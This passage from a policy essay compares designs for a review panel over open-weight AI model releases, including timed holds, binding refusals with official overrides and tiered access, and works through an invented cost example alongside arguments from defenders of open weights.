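A developer could reduce the delay by submitting the model before it is finished. Early submission might also help the review, since Larkins reports that NRC staff who brought the reactor committee in early were mostly positive about it, although some outsiders thought early involvement compromised the committee's independence. But the developer could then show the panel one version and publish another. Tse and colleagues list changes that should lead developers to test again, including new training data, new tools and a different form of release, and the same changes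 could restart the panel's review period.

A hold that expires also gives a developer a reason to delay the panel's review. The hold should therefore begin only when the reviewers have the weights and everything else they need.

How much the delay helps depends on the danger. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, 90 days may be enough for maintainers to fix many of them. The delay would help much less with a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because vaccines and better screening of DNA orders take far longer to put in place. A panel could be given the power to renew the hold, but without a limit on renewals it could block a release indefinitely, as OpenAI's committee could in principle do.

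#### A binding refusal with a written override

In the strongest of the four designs, a model the panel refuses stays unpublished unless an accountable official, such as a minister, overrules the panel in a signed and published decision. If harm follows, the public can see that the official is responsible. The panel and the official share responsibility for a refusal that stands, because the official could have reversed it.

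This design gives developers the most reason to evade it. A company could move the release to a subsidiary abroad, split a project into parts that each fall below the threshold, or lobby the official. Penalties would have to fall on the company and its directors, because punishing whoever uploaded the file would not undo the release.

Delay is the main practical difficulty. An official could leave panel seats empty to prevent a decision and force the default outcome, whether that is approval or denial. Free-speech safeguards like those Vagle recommends would limit how long an American developer has to wait for a decision.

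### Which way should the override point?

A written override lets an official correct a panel's mistaken refusal, but it also lets the official publish something that nobody can withdraw. A one-way override, like the federal rule for clinical trials in eCFR's *§ 56.112 Review by institution*, removes that danger because a minister could block a release that the panel had cleared but could not permit one that it had refused.

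The drawback is that an unreasonable refusal stands. Letting the developer come back with new evidence makes this less of a problem without giving the decision to anybody else. The FDA's rare second votes suggest that this can work, since every drug that had lost the first vote won the second. A refused developer could likewise remove a dangerous capability and resubmit, and the panel could be given a deadline for its second answer. In the United States, a one-way override might require the Senate to confirm the panel's members.

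The panel's refusal could also be binding while its approval remained advisory, so that the developer still had to decide whether to publish and could be held responsible for that decision. Biosafety committees work roughly this way, since a scientist with the committee's approval may still lack money or the university's permission. Companies could not then use clearance as a defense in court, but they would gain less from submitting, and some would ask why they should cooperate with a panel that can only hurt them. A modest reward, such as having courts count clearance as evidence of care, would address this objection without shifting the blame to the panel.

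### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the choice between advice and binding refusal. Suppose developers propose 100 open-weight releases. Ten would each do 100 units of harm, and the other 90 would each bring 5 units of benefit and do no harm. A panel reviews all of them and flags 8 of the 10 harmful models and 9 of the 90 harmless ones. The loss under each arrangement is the harm it allows plus the benefit it prevents.

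Without a panel, all ten harmful models are released, for a total loss of 10 × 100 = 1,000. If the panel's refusals are binding, the two harmful models it missed cause a loss of 200 and its nine needless refusals cause a loss of 9 × 5 = 45, for a total of 245.

Suppose the panel only advises, and developers follow 75% of its objections whether or not the objections are right. Developers then release two of the eight harmful models the panel flagged, along with the two it missed, at a cost of 400. They also hold back 75% of the nine harmless models it flagged, or 6.75 on average, at a cost of 33.75. The total cost is 433.75.

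The next table repeats the sums for harmful models that cause a loss of only 5 units each, and adds a ban on all open releases for comparison.

| Arrangement | Cost if each harmful model costs 100 | Cost if each harmful model costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No panel | 1,000 | 50 |
| Advice, with 75% of objections followed | 433.75 | 53.75 |
| Binding refusal | 245 | 55 |
| Ban on all open releases | 450 | 450 |

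The advisory panel objected to 17 of 100 models. If developers published the other 83 and followed 75% of the objections, they would have acted on its advice in about 96% of cases, which would look very successful by the usual measure. The cost would still be 77% higher than with binding refusals, because the remaining 4% includes two of the most harmful models.

Binding refusals are better than no panel when the harm prevented by the panel's eight correct refusals exceeds the benefit lost to its nine mistaken ones, or 8 × harm > 9 × benefit. With a benefit of 5 per model, the mistaken refusals lose 45, so the harm from each dangerous model must be more than 5.625. At a harm of 5, the correct refusals prevent only 40, and having no panel is better.

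Each additional objection that developers follow improves the overall outcome if the same condition holds and worsens it if the condition fails. Following some objections but not others is therefore the best policy only if someone can tell the panel's mistakes from its correct warnings.

An official with an override would need to tell wrongly flagged models from rightly flagged ones. Suppose the official frees half of the nine wrongly flagged models, which recovers 4.5 × 5 = 22.5 units of benefit. Releasing all eight rightly flagged models would do 800 units of harm, so the override does more good than harm only if it frees less than 22.5 ÷ 800, or about 2.8%, of them. The official must therefore be nearly 18 times as likely to free a harmless model as a harmful one. An official who has only the panel's own test results, and a company pressing for a release, is unlikely to be that accurate,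 but one with new evidence might be.

A hold needs a similar test. Suppose a harmless model loses a tenth of its benefit by waiting, so that the nine needless holds lose 4.5 instead of 45. The developers publish when the hold expires unless they have fixed or withdrawn the model. To match a binding refusal, the delay would have to prevent about 95% of the harm from the eight flagged models through fixes, withdrawals or better defenses. A 90-day hold might come close for a few software flaws, but it seems unlikely to do so for help with biological weapons.

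### What the example leaves out

#### Developers who do not submit

The example assumes that the panel sees every model. If refusals bind but a quarter of the releases, harmful and harmless alike, never reach the panel, the cost is 433.75, the same as for an advisory panel that sees every model and has 75% of its objections followed. A binding rule would therefore lose its advantage if it drove away a quarter of developers. The reckless ones would probably leave first, making the result worse.

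#### Panels that change when their word binds

Members may behave differently if they know that a refusal will cost a company a lot of money. If a binding panel became timid and caught only six of the ten harmful models, still with nine false alarms, the cost would be 445, slightly worse than advice from the bolder panel. Excessive caution does less damage in this example, since the panel would have to flag 47 of the 90 harmless models before its binding refusals cost more than advice.

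That comparison depends on harm being 20 times the benefit, but it suggests watching for panels that are too reluctant to block releases. Developers would complain loudly about an over-cautious panel, but nobody would notice an overly permissive one until something went wrong.

#### Panels that do not answer in time

Suppose the panel can review only half of the releases before its deadline. The total cost is 622.50 if the unreviewed models are released by default and 347.50 if they are never released. If the harm is 5 instead, releasing them by default costs 52.50 and never releasing them costs 252.50. The right default therefore depends on how dangerous the models are, and a single rule for every open release would be wrong for many of them.

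#### Rivals who publish anyway

Refusing a release prevents less harm when someone else has published a similar model or is about to. OpenAI found such models when it tested gpt-oss. In July 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) describes as rivaling products from Anthropic and OpenAI.

In the example, if rivals' models would cause 90% of the same harm anyway, the eight correct refusals prevent 80 units of harm instead of 800, which is still more than the 45 units of lost benefit. The lost benefit exceeds the prevented harm only if rivals would cause more than about 94% of the harm. Rivals would also supply some of the lost benefit, which raises this threshold.

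This favors refusal more than the companies suggest in their argument about competition, but the example treats each release separately. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether a series of small increases in risk has moved the point at which they should stop.

### Proposals for tiered release

Most published proposals would apply heavy review only to the most capable models. Tse and colleagues would base the level of review on how an open model compares with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that matches them would go through standardized tests, and one well below them would need only simplified testing and self-regulation by developers and users.

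A fixed level of measured capability would be a better trigger for binding authority than a comparison with the best closed models, though the comparison is easy to apply. If the best closed models are dangerous enough that their makers restrict who can use them, an open model that matches them is dangerous too, and anyone can remove its safeguards. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, an open model with an ability that one company restricts today could be available to download within a year.

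Tse and colleagues give a good reason to set that level lower than for closed models. A skilled team can strip out a model's safeguards once and publish the result, so ordinary users do not have to do it themselves.

Özcan and colleagues would give fewer people access to the most capable models instead of withholding them entirely. Credentialed researchers could download the weights through a program like those that control access to medical databases such as the UK Biobank. Others could work with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment where they never hold the weights. Özcan and colleagues concede that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements. A panel with these options could refuse full publication and advise on which kind of limited access to offer.

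Other proposals attach conditions to something developers want, much as NIH does with grants. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* offers AI companies protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would regularly publish capable open-weight models, each after it passed an independent risk evaluation. Leading companies keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear others will copy their abilities, so a company might want to fail the evaluation. Evaluators would therefore need protection from pressure to reject a model as well as pressure to approve one.

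Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet stated standards of performance and safety. The standards would bind only companies that wanted the money. That makes the plan easy to defend legally, but it would not restrain a developer with other funds.

In July 2026, Dario Amodei called for mandatory safety testing before release for both open and closed models, and denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open weights. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, favors review before release only for the leading laboratories' biggest models, with formal procedures that would be hard for officials to abuse. Those two limits would address much of the criticism of the government's secret review in 2026.

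### The case from defenders of open weights

Defenders of open models worry that any of these rules could become a ban. Lambert and Xu (2026) warn in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that new regulation could end open-source AI by accident as well as on purpose. By 3 August, more than 270 organizations had signed a 24 July letter urging American policymakers to avoid premature limits on open weights, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 companies, called a ban an "existential threat" to hundreds of businesses that build on such models.

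Masnick (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google signed the letter late and Anthropic did not. He accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while trying to prohibit everything that makes open models good.

Much of this opposition is to a general ban, which none of the four panel designs would impose. In the worked example, a ban also costs nearly twice as much as binding refusals, even when some of the models are very harmful. Careful drafting can reduce accidental overreach by including a published threshold, a deadline and a right to go to court. Masnick's complaint is harder to dismiss. A threshold that catches only the strongest models also catches the ones users most want, and if a developer's best model is above the threshold, a refusal is a ban on that model.

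Hedlin makes the strongest argument from competition. Most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so an American panel would rarely see the models that most needed review, and its refusals would mainly affect American developers. Hedlin thinks the United States should build its own leading open models and develop safeguards that users cannot easily remove, then share the methods abroad.

That plan depends on research into tamper-resistant safeguards that has not yet succeeded. Until it does, publishing a stronger American model would put another dangerous model into circulation, regardless of the effect on competition with China.

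Hedlin's diplomatic argument does not depend on the research. If the United States and China both publish advanced models, each would give up something comparable by accepting common safety standards, and China would have less reason to see an American proposal as an attempt to hold back its industry. Under common standards, a release panel in either country could refuse a model with less fear that the other would publish an equivalent.
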